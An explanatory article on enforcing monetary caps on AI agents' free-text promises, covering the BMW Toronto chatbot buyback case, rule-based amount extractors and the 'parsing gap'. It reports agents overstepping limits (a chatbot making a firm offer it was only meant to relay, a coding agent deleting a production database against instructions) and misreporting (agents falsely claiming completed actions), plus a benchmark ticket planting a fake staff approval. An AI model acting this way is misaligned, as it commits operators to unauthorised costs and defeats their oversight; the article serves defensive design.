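# Enforcing Numeric Limits on What AI Agents Promise in Free Text

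## What it means to cap what an agent says

Companies use AI agents, programs that run on large language models, to answer customers, bargain with suppliers and settle complaints in ordinary written language. The company that runs an agent, its operator, usually wants a cap, or numeric limit, on what the agent can give away, such as a highest price for a used car or a monthly total of refunds. Software has enforced caps on payments for decades, which is easy because a payment order lists its amount in a separate field. To enforce a cap on an agent's messages, a program has to find the amount in the prose, then determine whether the sentence promises that amount or only mentions it.

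The car dealership BMW Toronto ran into the problem in June 2026. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used BMW X3 there in 2023, and the car was back in the workshop with expensive faults. He asked whether the dealership would buy it back, and soon received text messages from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". He did not know that Quinn was a chatbot. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which retells a report by CBC News, Quinn confirmed the balance on his car loan and then offered exactly that amount, C$27,162.79. Giacomelli tried a higher figure to see what would happen. Quinn replied that it "sounds reasonable", said that "the team" would consider it, and proposed to "lock in today at 3:30". Jalopnik gives the higher figure as $28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives it as $28,000.

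Then a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. The dealership put the car's value at about C$20,000. Its sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the buyback price, and that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers made by people. After CBC called, the dealership reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that Giacomelli accepted at once. The dealership now lets only human employees present buyback offers.

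*It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, concluded that a firm offer had gone out without an adequate human checkpoint. That seems right, but a human checkpoint uses the staff time the chatbot was meant to save. The obvious alternative is to have a program check offers before they go out.

### From a message to a decision

Suppose the dealership had put such a program between Quinn and the customer's phone, with a cap of C$20,000 for this car. The program holds back each finished message while its extractor, which may be a set of hand-written patterns or another language model, finds the amounts and commitments in it. The program then normalises the amounts, converting them all to the unit of the cap. It compares the result with the cap and releases or blocks the message.

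Only the comparison is trivially reliable. Any computer will find that 27,162.79 is more than 20,000, and will find it every time.

Normalisation can go wrong when a cap doesn't specify a currency. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, gives the offer as C$27,162.79, or US$19,385.68 at that week's exchange rate. A program that converted the offer to US dollars and compared it with a cap entered as 20,000, with no currency, would have let it through. The same ambiguity appears harmlessly in the press coverage, where Edelstein's headline gives the extra payment as $5,000 and Carscoops reports a $7,000 mistake. Both figures are correct, the first in US dollars and the second in Canadian dollars.

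Extraction is harder still. An extractor would easily have found the figure in Quinn's first offer, which had a dollar sign in front of it. But "sounds reasonable" refers to a number in the customer's message, so an extractor that reads only the outgoing text returns nothing. The message about the appointment contains a number, 3:30, that isn't an amount of money.

According to Shadbolt, the wrong figure got in before the chatbot wrote anything. If the dealership's system had filled in the cap from the same faulty information, the program would have compared 27,162.79 with 27,162.79 and released the offer. Comparing the agent's text with the cap cannot reveal that the cap itself is wrong, so somebody has to set the cap from a source unaffected by the agent's mistakes or by errors in the information it receives.

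Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a model's answer against rules in formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes separate steps for reading the answer and comparing it with the rules. First, several language models translate the text into statements about named variables, so that an employee's "2 years" of service becomes a tenure of 24 months. Then an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, tests those statements against the rules. AWS calls the second step mathematically sound but warns that the first may contain errors. If the rules are right and a test still gives an odd result, AWS advises customers to check the translation for errors.

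Even converting years to months depends on how the operator has described the variable in plain English. AWS warns that if the description is vague, the models may fail to convert the figure or may not assign it at all. A verdict of VALID also covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass as valid if the rules have no variable for whether the note is fake. A promise of money can go untranslated in the same way, and then the solver's proof, though correct, does not cover it. AWS lists the untranslated passages next to the verdict and tells customers to treat them as a warning, but the operator has to decide what to do with the message.

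### The parsing gap

Suppose a shop lets its support agent give each customer at most $200 in refunds and credits per month. The customer is the agent's counterparty, meaning the party it writes to. In other settings, the counterparty might be a supplier or another company's agent. A customer writes that her new coffee machine arrived broken and that she wants her $350 back. The agent answers, "That's fair, I'll sort it out for you today." She will expect $350, but the extractor finds no amount in the reply.

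Messages like this one make up the parsing gap, and it is worth defining exactly. Let m be a message and h the history before it, meaning everything that has already passed between the agent and this counterparty. Let v(m, h) be the amount to which a reasonable recipient would take m, coming after h, to commit the operator. Let e(m, h) be the amount that the extractor returns, with ∅ for an empty result, and let L be the cap. The parsing gap is the set

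G = { (m, h) : v(m, h) > L, and either e(m, h) ≤ L or e(m, h) = ∅ }.

For the coffee machine, v is 350, e is ∅ and L is 200, so the message is in G. The definition also covers an extractor that returns a number that is too small. The shop's cap applies to a monthly total, so v must include what the agent granted earlier in the month. If the agent gave a customer $150 on the 3rd and promises the same customer $80 on the 20th, v is 230, but an extractor that reads only the second message returns 80. To get v right, the check needs a ledger, a record outside the model of everything the agent has already committed to that customer in the period.

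The awkward part of the definition is v, because it depends on a reader and no program computes it. In the BMW exchange, the remark that "the team" would consider the higher figure counts against a commitment to that figure, while the appointment to "lock in" counts in favour of some commitment. Edelstein reports that a lawyer whom CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place because the chatbot had set up the meeting, though whether there was a contract in law is a separate matter. Careful readers could differ about v there, as they can about many ordinary sentences from a support desk. An operator can therefore estimate the size of the gap by having people label a sample of messages, but cannot list the messages in it.

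The reader looks for a commitment, meaning a statement that a reasonable recipient would take as an offer, acceptance or promise by the operator, rather than a mere mention of a number. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that promise to do things later, and lists what does not count as a commitment, including statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions to the user, descriptions of other systems, and text that the agent drafts for the user to send. Support agents often write such sentences, and many contain amounts. For example, "our gift cards go up to $500" does not promise anyone $500.

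Tang and colleagues also exclude plain offers from their main count, reasoning that the agent will run again when the user replies. That makes sense for reminders but would be a mistake for money. If an agent offers a $300 credit, the customer only has to say "yes", and the shop may be bound before the agent replies again.

The history h is also not fully trustworthy, because the counterparty writes half of it. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives a support agent a ticket with a planted comment, in which the customer claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. If the agent's reply confirms "what my colleague agreed", it contains no figure but refers to terms that the customer chose.

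An extractor can also err in the opposite direction. From "your $640 order has shipped" it may return 640, and the check then blocks a harmless message. Such cases lie outside G because they commit the operator to nothing, but a stricter extractor produces more of them. An operator who is more concerned about the gap than about false alarms can have the check fail closed, which means that it blocks whatever it cannot fully interpret. But if every empty result counts as a failure to interpret, the check blocks even a simple greeting. The extractor therefore has to distinguish a message without a commitment from a message with a commitment whose amount it could not determine, and it got the second judgement wrong in the coffee machine example. Failing closed also doesn't help when the extractor returns 80 and the true total is 230, because nothing in the result marks it as doubtful.

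A cap is binding if no message or action of the agent can cause the operator to exceed it. If the operator enforces the cap by reading messages, it is binding only if G is empty for every message the model might write and every history a customer might bring about. This is much stricter than requiring a low error rate. A check that misses one over-limit promise in a thousand may be good enough for a shop with a $200 cap, but customers talk to one another, and phrasing that got through once will probably get through again.

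### Words, obligations and money

A $200 cap can limit what the agent writes, the obligation its words create for the shop, or the money that leaves the shop's account. These often go together, and it is easy to install a control on one and assume that it controls the others.

Money is the easiest thing to limit. An agent moves money through a tool call, which is the model's request for other software to carry out an action, such as issuing a refund, with named arguments that include the amount. A gate is deterministic code that allows or refuses a tool call before it takes effect. It can add the amount to the total in the ledger and compare the sum with 200 without interpreting any text. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated gate of this kind that refused refunds above $500. The gate blocked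 every forbidden call that reached it. The researchers work for Skilder, a company that builds such a layer, and they did not test a live payment system, but the result is what one would expect from comparing two numbers.

The gate does not limit what the agent writes. In another task in the Era benchmark, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. Without such a tool, the agent has a credit cap of zero, the strictest possible, but it can still tell the customer that the credit is on its way. In a further task, a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer, and a reply that promises it is wrong.

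Tang and colleagues call this sort of promise an empty commitment, meaning that the agent promises a later action that neither its tools nor its runtime can carry out. They tested requests such as reminders and callbacks rather than refunds, so their rates do not directly apply to promises about money. Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about their runtime, made empty promises or claimed to have done things they had not in 45.9% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. When a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made the promise without using it.

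Their method also has a limitation that matters for numeric caps. The checker treats a promise as backed up if the agent called the right kind of tool, without comparing the call's arguments to the promise. That is reasonable for their purpose, but if the shop used this check, an agent that promised $350 and refunded $50 would pass.

The operator wants to limit the obligation, which no program can observe directly. The obligation depends on the words, the history, what the customer could reasonably believe and ultimately the law. A control on words can be too strict. A rule against any figure above 200 would block "I'm afraid we can't refund the full $350", a refusal the shop wants its agent to be able to send. The same rule would allow "that's fair, I'll sort it out", which contains no figure but could be taken as a promise. A control on money comes too late, because it stops the agent from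 paying but leaves the customer with a written promise and a complaint. None of the accounts of the BMW case mentions a payment by the chatbot. People at the dealership agreed to pay the extra C$7,000 after a string of text messages and a call from a reporter.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose a cap is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model, for example "Never offer more than $200 per customer per month." Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" policy enforcement and presents a framework that explains what is wrong with it.

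The framework places each policy on two scales. Its definition can be strict, like a list of forbidden words, or fuzzy, like "prevent hateful speech". Its enforcement can be hard or soft. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, as when an access-control system refuses a user who lacks a permission. Soft mechanisms rely on a machine-learning model and come without guarantees, but they may be the only option for a fuzzy policy. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, gives the example of a rule against sycophancy, which nobody can define precisely enough for deterministic code. It is a mistake to rely on a request in the prompt to enforce a strict policy when a hard mechanism exists. In Baracaldo's example, a coding agent was clearly told to change nothing but deleted a production database, a deletion that ordinary access control would have blocked.

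An instruction in a prompt influences what the model writes, along with everything else in the conversation, and nothing afterwards checks whether the model followed it. Models depart from their instructions even when nobody is trying to make them. Baracaldo cites experiments by Rishi Jha and colleagues in which agents took dangerous actions in 64.7% of runs with simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file. People also try to make models depart from their instructions by using jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are texts written to override what the operator told the model, and a customer who wants a larger refund has a motive to do this.

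Stettler and colleagues tested the milder kind of pressure. A user made a normal support request, then claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts and demanded that the agent delete them at once. When six models had access to every tool and only hints in the tool descriptions to restrain them, they behaved safely in 58.3% of 60 trials. When the software blocked access to the administrator's tools, they behaved safely in all 60. The pattern is similar with money. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports that language-model agents with a budget rule released plans over the limit in 15–30% of cases. These plans exceeded the limit only slightly, which suggests that the rule influenced the agents somewhat but did not stop them.

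*Agent Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction for the computing resources that agents use. Prompts that state the remaining budget are soft enforcement, "best-effort" at most, while the hard layer operates outside the model, between its actions. That layer counts iterations, calls to outside services and elapsed time, and halts the agent when a count reaches its limit. Code can count all of these without understanding language, but counting the dollars an agent has promised requires understanding what it wrote.

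This makes the $200 cap hard to place on Baracaldo's scales. The cap is strict when it applies to refunds made through a tool, and a gate can enforce it hard. When it applies to messages, it combines a strict number with the fuzzy word "promise". One of Baracaldo's own examples has the same mixture, presenting "Remove SSN and names" as a concrete rule that regular expressions, patterns for matching strings of characters, can enforce. That works for Social Security numbers because they have a fixed format, which names and promises lack.

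Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance, and the shop has good reason to keep the instruction, because an agent that knows the cap will probably make fewer over-limit promises that a check could miss. The check's guarantee depends on the extractor. If the extractor is a language model, the whole check is soft, even if the comparison after it is exact. If the extractor is a set of fixed patterns, the check is deterministic but covers only the phrasings its author thought of.

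## How rule extractors turn a sentence into a number

The simplest rule extractor is a single regular expression. For the shop's support agent, a programmer might write `\$[0-9]+(\.[0-9]{2})?`, which matches a dollar sign, the digits after it and, if present, a decimal point with two more digits. The table shows what this pattern matches in seven messages the agent could send to a customer who has had no refund or credit that month. The third column gives the amount each message commits the shop to.

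| Message from the agent | Pattern returns | Should return | Effect under the $200 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded $150 to your card." | 150 | 150 | released, correctly |
| "I can refund $250 for the broken grinder." | 250 | 250 | blocked, correctly |
| "We'll refund $1,250 today." | 1 | 1,250 | released, wrongly |
| "I'll credit your account with 300 dollars." | nothing | 300 | released, wrongly |
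| "You'll get two hundred and fifty bucks back." | nothing | 250 | released, wrongly |
| "Your $950 order has shipped." | 950 | nothing | blocked, wrongly |
| "Unfortunately, $400 is more than I can refund." | 400 | nothing | blocked, wrongly |

The pattern catches one of the four promises above $200 and blocks two of the three harmless messages. The three misses are fairly easy to fix. The pattern stops at the comma in "$1,250" and returns 1, but a longer pattern could accept commas, the word "dollars" and a list of number words. This would not fix the last two rows, where the pattern extracts the correct amount but the message mentions it without promising it.

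### Reading the amount

Few programmers write all these patterns themselves, because libraries exist. Facebook's Duckling works inside Rasa, a framework for building chatbots, and Microsoft's Recognizers-Text supplied the currency detection in Microsoft's own language-understanding service. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious extractor, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and then applies 61 rules to it.

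Suppose the agent writes, "Sorry about the delay to order 48213. Of the $640 you paid, I can give you back two hundred and fifty bucks by 12 June." The rule extractor should extract a commitment of 250 US dollars.

The extractor first has to find the numbers. A search for digits finds 48213, 640 and 12 but misses the promised amount, which is written in words, so the extractor also needs a dictionary of number words and a rule for combining them, here 2 × 100 + 50. CQE's dictionary also covers fractions such as "half" and suffixes such as "B" for billion. The extractor also has to discard some numbers. CQE removes dates and phone numbers with regular expressions, and a later filter drops the 500 in "S&P 500". A general library won't have a rule for the shop's order numbers, so the shop would have to write one to discard 48213.

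The extractor next has to interpret scale words and separators. The example phrases in Hackage's *Duckling.AmountOfMoney.EN.Corpus* require "$10K" and "$10,000" to give the same result. A separate list for American English, Facebook's *Duckling.AmountOfMoney.EN.US.Corpus*, requires "a grand" to give 1,000 dollars and "grand" by itself to give no result. Separators vary by country. A German customer reads "1.250 €" as 1,250 euros, but a rule written for English would interpret it as 1.25. Recognizers-Text handles this by adapting a common core of rules to each language. A mistake at this stage can shrink an amount a thousandfold, which can let a promise above the cap pass the comparison.

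Duckling builds amounts from smaller pieces. Each rule has a pattern and a production, according to GitLink's *Duckling*, a mirror of the library's documentation. The pattern matches either characters or pieces that earlier rules have recognised, and the production turns the match into a new piece. In the shop's message, one rule recognises "two hundred and fifty" as a number, another recognises "bucks" as a currency without a value, and a third joins them. A phrase may have several readings, so Duckling ranks them with classifiers trained on its example phrases. This is presumably why *A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020) calls Duckling a probabilistic context-free grammar.

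Rules that are sensible individually can combine badly. On Rasa's forum, llotus_eater reported in *Duckling behaves weirdly when amount-of-money and number is combines in one sentence* that "price range between $15 and 243" came out as a single price of $17.43. Facebook's *Duckling.AmountOfMoney.EN.Rules* contains a rule, meant for phrases like "twenty dollar and 43", that matches a whole number of dollars followed by "and" and another whole number, which it treats as cents. A function in Facebook's *Duckling.AmountOfMoney.Helpers* then divides the second number by 100 and adds it to the first. Neither piece of code requires the second number to be below 100, so 243 was converted to $2.43 and added to the $15.

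By the same arithmetic, an offer of "between $150 and 400" would come out as $154 and pass the shop's cap. If the writer puts the currency on the last number, as in "between 15 and 243$", Duckling returns the correct range. llotus_eater avoided the problem by replacing the dollar sign with the word "dollar" before extraction. This is an odd fix, because the library's own examples use "dollar" in the kind of phrase that the cents rule is meant to catch.

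A check can misuse a range even when the extractor reads it correctly. For "at least $150", Duckling returns a minimum of 150 and no maximum. A check that compares the 150 with the cap would release the message, although the agent has put no upper limit on its offer. The check should compare the maximum with the cap and treat a missing maximum as a failure.

An extractor must also identify the currency. Duckling reads "42 bucks" as 42 in an unnamed currency, and the sample output in Microsoft's documentation gives the unit as "Dollar", with no country. That hardly matters for a shop that sells only in the United States, but it would have mattered for BMW Toronto. Other currency words have meanings unrelated to money. CQE's dictionary has 18 ambiguous forms, such as "pound", and for each one CQE uses a small language model trained to choose the meaning from context. In a test with ten sentences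 per form, the model for "¥" identified every Japanese yen correctly but none of the Chinese yuan. A yuan is worth many times more than a yen, so a check that then converted the amount to another currency would have made it far too small.

The amount must then be converted to the cap's unit. Extractors leave much of this conversion to the operator. CQE turns "cm" into "centimetre" but doesn't convert centimetres to metres. Duckling returns "ten cents" as 10 with the unit "cent", so the shop's program has to divide by 100.

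### What the amount refers to

The extractor must now work out which of the two sums in the shop's message, 640 and 250, is the price of the order and which is the refund. CQE's term for what a quantity describes is its "concept". CQE looks for the concept near words such as "for", "of" and "at", then tries the subject of the verb closest to the number, and then several other places in the sentence if those fail. It finds concepts less well than it reads numbers, and Almasian and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is often implicit and hard even for human annotators to identify.

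The shop has order data that a general extractor lacks, so it could ignore any amount equal to the order total. This would stop the false alarm on "Your $950 order has shipped", but it would also let through "I'll refund your $950", because a full refund equals the order total.

Duckling, Recognizers-Text and CQE don't determine whether a sentence commits the shop to an amount or only mentions it. They extract the same $400 from "I'll refund $400" and "I can't refund $400". The shop would have to add its own rules, perhaps blocking a large amount only if "refund" or "credit" appears in the same sentence without a negative word. That rule releases the message about the shipped order. But it still blocks "$400 is more than I can refund", which has no negative word, and it releases "It's no trouble to refund $400", which contains "no". Any condition that releases some harmless messages will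 probably release some harmful ones too.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built an early bot that bargained in English. They also collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over items from Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. The bot's parser used regular expressions and an ordered list of rules to reduce each message to a rough summary, such as `propose(price=150)`. It labelled the first price in a conversation a proposal and a new price a counter-offer. If a message had no price but contained a phrase like "go lower", the parser labelled it a vague price. As printed, the rules also treat "no" and "not" as disagreement, so the parser would label "no problem, it's a deal" a disagreement.

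The parser that He and colleagues built for their bargaining bot accepted a number as a price if it had a dollar sign next to it. It accepted a bare number only if the words on either side had appeared beside prices in the training data and the number was no more than 1.5 times the listing price, or $412.50 for a television listed at $275. The upper limit makes sense for a bargaining bot, because a large bare number in an advertisement is more likely to be a model number or a year than a price. But it is wrong for enforcing a cap on what a buying agent may offer, because if the agent wrote "I'll give you 500" for that television, the parser would discard the number as too high. The researchers weren't trying to enforce anything, and a misreading only led their bot to make a poor move in an experiment.

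### How accurate the extractors are

Researchers usually report three scores for extraction. Precision is the share of returned quantities that are correct, recall is the share of quantities in the text that the extractor finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Almasian and colleagues tested CQE on NewsQuant, their own set of 590 news sentences containing 904 quantities. CQE's F1 was lower the closer the task came to what a cap requires. It was 92.0% for the number alone and 85.6% for the number with its unit. For the concept, it was 76.1% when partial matches counted and 57.0% when only exact matches did.

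CQE and its competitors were also tested on 180 sentences about money, most of which Microsoft had written to test Recognizers-Text. Quantulum3 is another open-source library built on regular expressions.

| Extractor | Number: precision | Number: recall | Number and unit: precision | Number and unit: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQE | 82.6% | 85.9% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| Recognizers-Text | 67.4% | 91.8% | 46.7% | 63.5% |
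| Quantulum3 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 29.5% | 36.1% |

Recognizers-Text's recall on money alone may well be higher than the 63.5% in the right-hand columns. Almasian and colleagues added labels for every other quantity in the sentences, such as the "3 years" in a sentence about earning $10,000 in three years, and Recognizers-Text handles only certain types of quantity. They were also comparing their own system, CQE, with its rivals. Still, CQE failed to return the correct number and unit for almost a fifth of the quantities in short, plain sentences, and most of its errors on the news sentences came from mistakes in the grammatical analysis its rules depend on.

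The high recall and low precision of Recognizers-Text in the first two columns were partly deliberate. Chen, Chen and Karlsson (2023), in *Dataset and Baseline System for Multi-lingual Extraction and Normalization*, explain that its designers wanted predictable output, favoured recall because later stages can filter out false matches, and chose rules that people without linguistic training could change. All three choices suit a check on a cap. The paper's dataset, NTX, is closer to chat than news articles are. It has more than 26,000 sentences in 14 languages, and about 13% of the cases contain only the expression itself, like a customer's one-line answer to a question. Like the other datasets, it labels amounts but not promises.

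Newer extractors score higher. Quinex, from the German research centre in Jülich, finds quantities with a small language model and then converts them to standard form with rules. Its scores vary a good deal with what counts as success. Helmholtz's *quinex* reports an F1 of 96.3% for finding quantities in the test set, or 98.1% if alternative correct answers count. When the developers ran the whole system on four scientific papers, it identified 92.0% of the quantities and got the quantity, the thing measured and the property measured all correct in 70% of statements. *Automated Extraction of Techno-Economic Data from 76,000 Energy System Studies* (2026) used Quinex and quotes the figure of over 98%.

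The 70% figure is more relevant to the shop, because finding 250 doesn't help if the check attaches it to the order instead of the refund. Quinex's developers trained it on scientific articles and Wikipedia, which differ from the shop's text, and they warn that it may do worse on other kinds of writing. They have begun to classify statements by type, such as goals or observations, but say this part is not very accurate. This classification is the closest these tools come to distinguishing a promise from a mention.

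In *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026) reviewed extraction from medical papers. They also found that hand-written patterns identify percentages and ranges with high precision, but that systems have trouble linking a number to the right thing, especially when the two are far apart in the document. They conclude that recent systems combining rules, models and validation have not yet proved reliable from end to end.

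A language model can also write the rules, which people can then read and edit. *RuleChef* (2026) tests this approach and finds that F1 varied by about three points between repeated runs, even for entities with a fairly regular format. The finished rules always give the same output for the same text, but an operator who regenerates them may get a check that misses different cases.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure for a cap

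An F1 score counts every wrong quantity as one error, regardless of its effect. If an extractor reads $40 as $45, the shop's check still makes the right decision. If it reads $1,250 as $1, the shop may owe the difference. F1 also gives precision and recall the same weight, although holding a harmless message and sending an over-limit promise have very different consequences.

Over-limit messages are also rare, so they barely affect an average. If one message in 200 promises more than the cap, a check that returns nothing and releases everything makes the right decision on 99.5% of messages.

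The choice of test sentences can also hide misses. *Mining Measured Information from Text* (2015) evaluated an extractor on a random sample of sentences that contained a numeric value, which made it possible to count both missed quantities and false finds. That was sensible for a tool that searches technical reports, but the test could not detect misses in sentences without a number, and some promises contain no number.

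What the operator needs is the recall on messages above the cap, in other words the share of them that the check blocks. Call it R. Let N be the number of messages that the agent writes in a month and r the share of them that commit the shop to more than the cap allows. There are N·r such messages, and the check misses a share 1 − R of them, so

expected over-limit messages released = N·r·(1 − R).

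The cost on the other side depends on f, the share of harmless messages that the check blocks:

expected harmless messages blocked = N·(1 − r)·f.

R is measured over messages, while the recall in the published tables is measured over quantities. R can be lower than that recall because an extractor may find the number but misjudge what it refers to. It can also be higher by luck. In the message about order 48213, the simple dollar pattern misses the promised 250 but finds the 640 that the customer paid, so it correctly blocks the message, but because of the wrong number.

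If a shop's agent writes 100,000 messages a month, with r at 0.5%, R at 92% and f at 3%, the check blocks 460 of the 500 over-limit messages and releases 40. It also blocks 2,985 harmless messages, so fewer than one in seven of the messages it blocks is over the limit. Tightening the rules until R is 99% and f is 10% would reduce the over-limit messages released to 5 but increase the harmless messages blocked to 9,950.

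Which setting is better depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that each over-limit message the check releases costs the shop $120 beyond the cap, and that clearing each harmless message it holds takes $2 worth of staff time. The looser check then costs $10,770, made up of $4,800 in broken limits and $5,970 in staff time. The tighter one costs $20,500, made up of $600 and $19,900. On these invented but not absurd figures, a shop that only wants to save money should choose the looser check and accept the 40 leaks. Neither setting is acceptable if the cap must be binding, because both release some messages that exceed it.

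The shop also can't easily show that its check is good enough. To expect no more than one leak a month, it needs R to be at least 99.8%. If the check misses none of a random sample of n over-limit messages, the shop can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. To show that the miss rate is below 0.2%, it therefore needs about 1,500 over-limit messages with no misses. If one message in 200 is over the limit, people would have to read about 300,000 messages to find that many, which is everything the agent writes in three months. By comparison, NewsQuant has 904 quantities.

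The formula gives an average for one month's mixture of phrasings, and that mixture can change quickly. A rule extractor that misses a phrasing misses it every time. If an update to the underlying model leads the agent to write "300 dollars" instead of "$300", the simple pattern goes from catching those promises to missing all of them, without any change to the code. Once someone notices and adds a rule for "dollars", the check will catch that phrasing just as consistently, provided the new rule doesn't interfere with an old one, as Duckling's rule for cents did.

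## Offers that exceed the cap without stating an over-limit number

Much of the wording that a rule extractor misses is ordinary bargaining language. People shorten numbers, refer back to each other's figures and promise to pay bills they haven't seen. Language models learned to write from people. The table lists eight messages that the shop's agent could send to customers who have had no refund or credit that month. The extractor here is better than the simple dollar pattern. It reads digits, number words and currency names correctly, but it returns an amount only if it finds a currency, and it reads only the outgoing message.

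| Message from the agent | Background | Extractor returns | Commits the shop to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can refund two-fifty for the grinder." | The grinder cost $300 | nothing | $250 |
| "I'll give you half of it back." | The order cost $640 | nothing | $320 |
| "I'll credit you $25 a month for a year." | None needed | 25 | $300 |
| "I'll refund you €190." | A euro costs $1.10 | 190 | $209 |
| "Sounds reasonable, consider it done." | The customer asked for $260 | nothing | $260 |
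| "Let's go with the first figure you named." | The customer asked for $400, then for $180 | nothing | $400 |
| "We'll cover the damage to your worktop." | The repair will cost $900, but nobody knows that yet | nothing | $900 |
| "If the courier confirms the loss, you'll get your money back." | The order cost $480 | nothing | $480, if the courier confirms |

The check releases all eight. A programmer could write a rule to catch any one of them, but each rule would still miss some offers.

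### Amounts that need a calculation

In a shop, "two-fifty" can mean $250 or $2.50. A rule that always reads it as 250 catches the promise about the grinder, but it also blocks a "two-fifty" refund for a packet of paper filters. The rule still misses "a couple of hundred and change". If the extractor reads "a couple" as two, it returns exactly 200, which the cap allows, and leaves out "and change", which puts the promise over the cap.

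Longer lists of phrasings help less than one might expect. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reviews experiments on the words people choose for computer commands, such as "delete", "erase" or "trash" for removing a file. Two people chose the same word 7–18% of the time. Even with 20 synonyms for a command, the chance of a match was only about 80%. Another group listed 7,000 ways to ask a database one question about programmers who work for department managers. There are fewer ways to say $250, but a rule also has to recognise the promise around the number. People can word a promise as freely as a question.

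To catch "half of it back", the rule finds fractions and percentages and multiplies them by the order total in the shop's records. Half of $640 is $320, so the check blocks the message. The rule assumes that "it" means the whole order, including delivery, and that the customer has only one order open. The rule misses "we'll match what you paid", which contains no fraction. Another rule could replace "what you paid" with the order total, but that wouldn't help with "we'll match the other shop's price", because the shop's records don't contain that price.

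Catching the credit of $25 a month requires a rule that multiplies the rate by the number of periods. The whole $300 counts toward the cap in the month the agent sends the message, because the cap limits what the agent commits the shop to in a month, not what the shop pays out. If the shop instead counted each payment in the month it fell due, the agent could promise $200 a month for ten years without exceeding the cap.

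Often the message doesn't state the number of periods. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting a personal assistant from other companies' agents, gives the example of a travel agent that quotes "about 145 euros a night, from the 15th to the 18th of March". The three nights come to about €435, but the message doesn't include that total. The paper calls a hand-written parser for such text "brittle and inherently incomplete". A rule that subtracts dates would handle the hotel quote, but it would fail on "$25 a month until your replacement arrives".

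To check the refund in euros, the rule only has to convert €190 to dollars and compare the result with the cap, but the result depends on the date of the exchange rate. At 1.10 dollars to the euro, the refund is $209 and exceeds the cap. If the rate is 1.05 on the day of the promise, the refund is $199.50 and the check releases it. The refund will still cost $209 if the rate rises to 1.10 before the shop pays. The shop could leave a margin below the cap to allow for this, or block any promise in a foreign currency.

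### Amounts in the other side's message

When an agent replies "Sounds reasonable", as the BMW Toronto chatbot did, it accepts a figure that only the customer has stated. The obvious rule is to keep a list of acceptance phrases and, when the agent uses one, return the latest amount in the customer's messages. For the example in the table, this rule returns 260, so the check blocks the agent's message.

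If the programmer adds "let's go with" to the list, the same rule misreads the next message in the table. The customer's latest amount was $180, so the extractor returns 180 for a promise of $400. A better rule would number the amounts in the conversation and look up "first", "last" or "the higher one", but it would also need a way to separate refund requests from other amounts. If the customer wrote "I paid $640 for this, so I think $400 is fair", the first amount is the price and the first refund request is $400. The rule would also miss "what you asked for on Monday" if she asked by phone.

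Acceptance doesn't need words. In March 2021 a grain company in Saskatchewan sent the farmer Chris Achter a photo of a contract for 87 tonnes of flax, with the text "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji, then delivered no flax. Achter testified that the emoji only confirmed receipt of the contract. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan, in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), upheld a ruling that the emoji meant approval. The test was what a reasonable bystander who knew the background would conclude, and the background included earlier contracts that the two sides had made by text message. Achter had approved those contracts with replies such as "yup", "okay" or "looks good", according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), which records that the court refused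 to hear a further appeal.

Achter's company had to pay C$82,200.21, which was the difference between the contract price and the November market price, multiplied by 87 tonnes, so no extractor could have found that amount in the messages. Even one that read the photo would have found only the contract price of C$17 a bushel.

The shop could add "okay" and the thumbs-up to its list of acceptances, but the check would then also block "okay, I've got your photos" whenever the customer had mentioned a large amount, because both replies can acknowledge a message as well as accept an offer. Brennan reports the same problem with synonyms for commands, where two people who chose the same word in an application with only 25 commands meant the same command only 15% of the time.

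### Promises without a definite amount

When the agent promises to cover the damage to a worktop, nobody knows what the repair will cost. The $900 in the table is the final bill. An open-ended promise like this has no single committed amount v at the time of writing. The cautious approach is to set v to the most the promise could oblige the shop to pay, which exceeds any cap because nothing in the sentence limits the bill.

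A rule could therefore block words such as "cover" and "pay for" when no maximum follows. It would catch the worktop offer and allow "we'll cover up to $150 of the damage", as an operator would probably want. But it would also block "your warranty covers the pump", which only describes an existing right, and it would miss "you won't be out of pocket" and "we'll make this right". People would also find "we'll make this right" hard to judge, since the customer may expect a refund, a new machine or only an apology.

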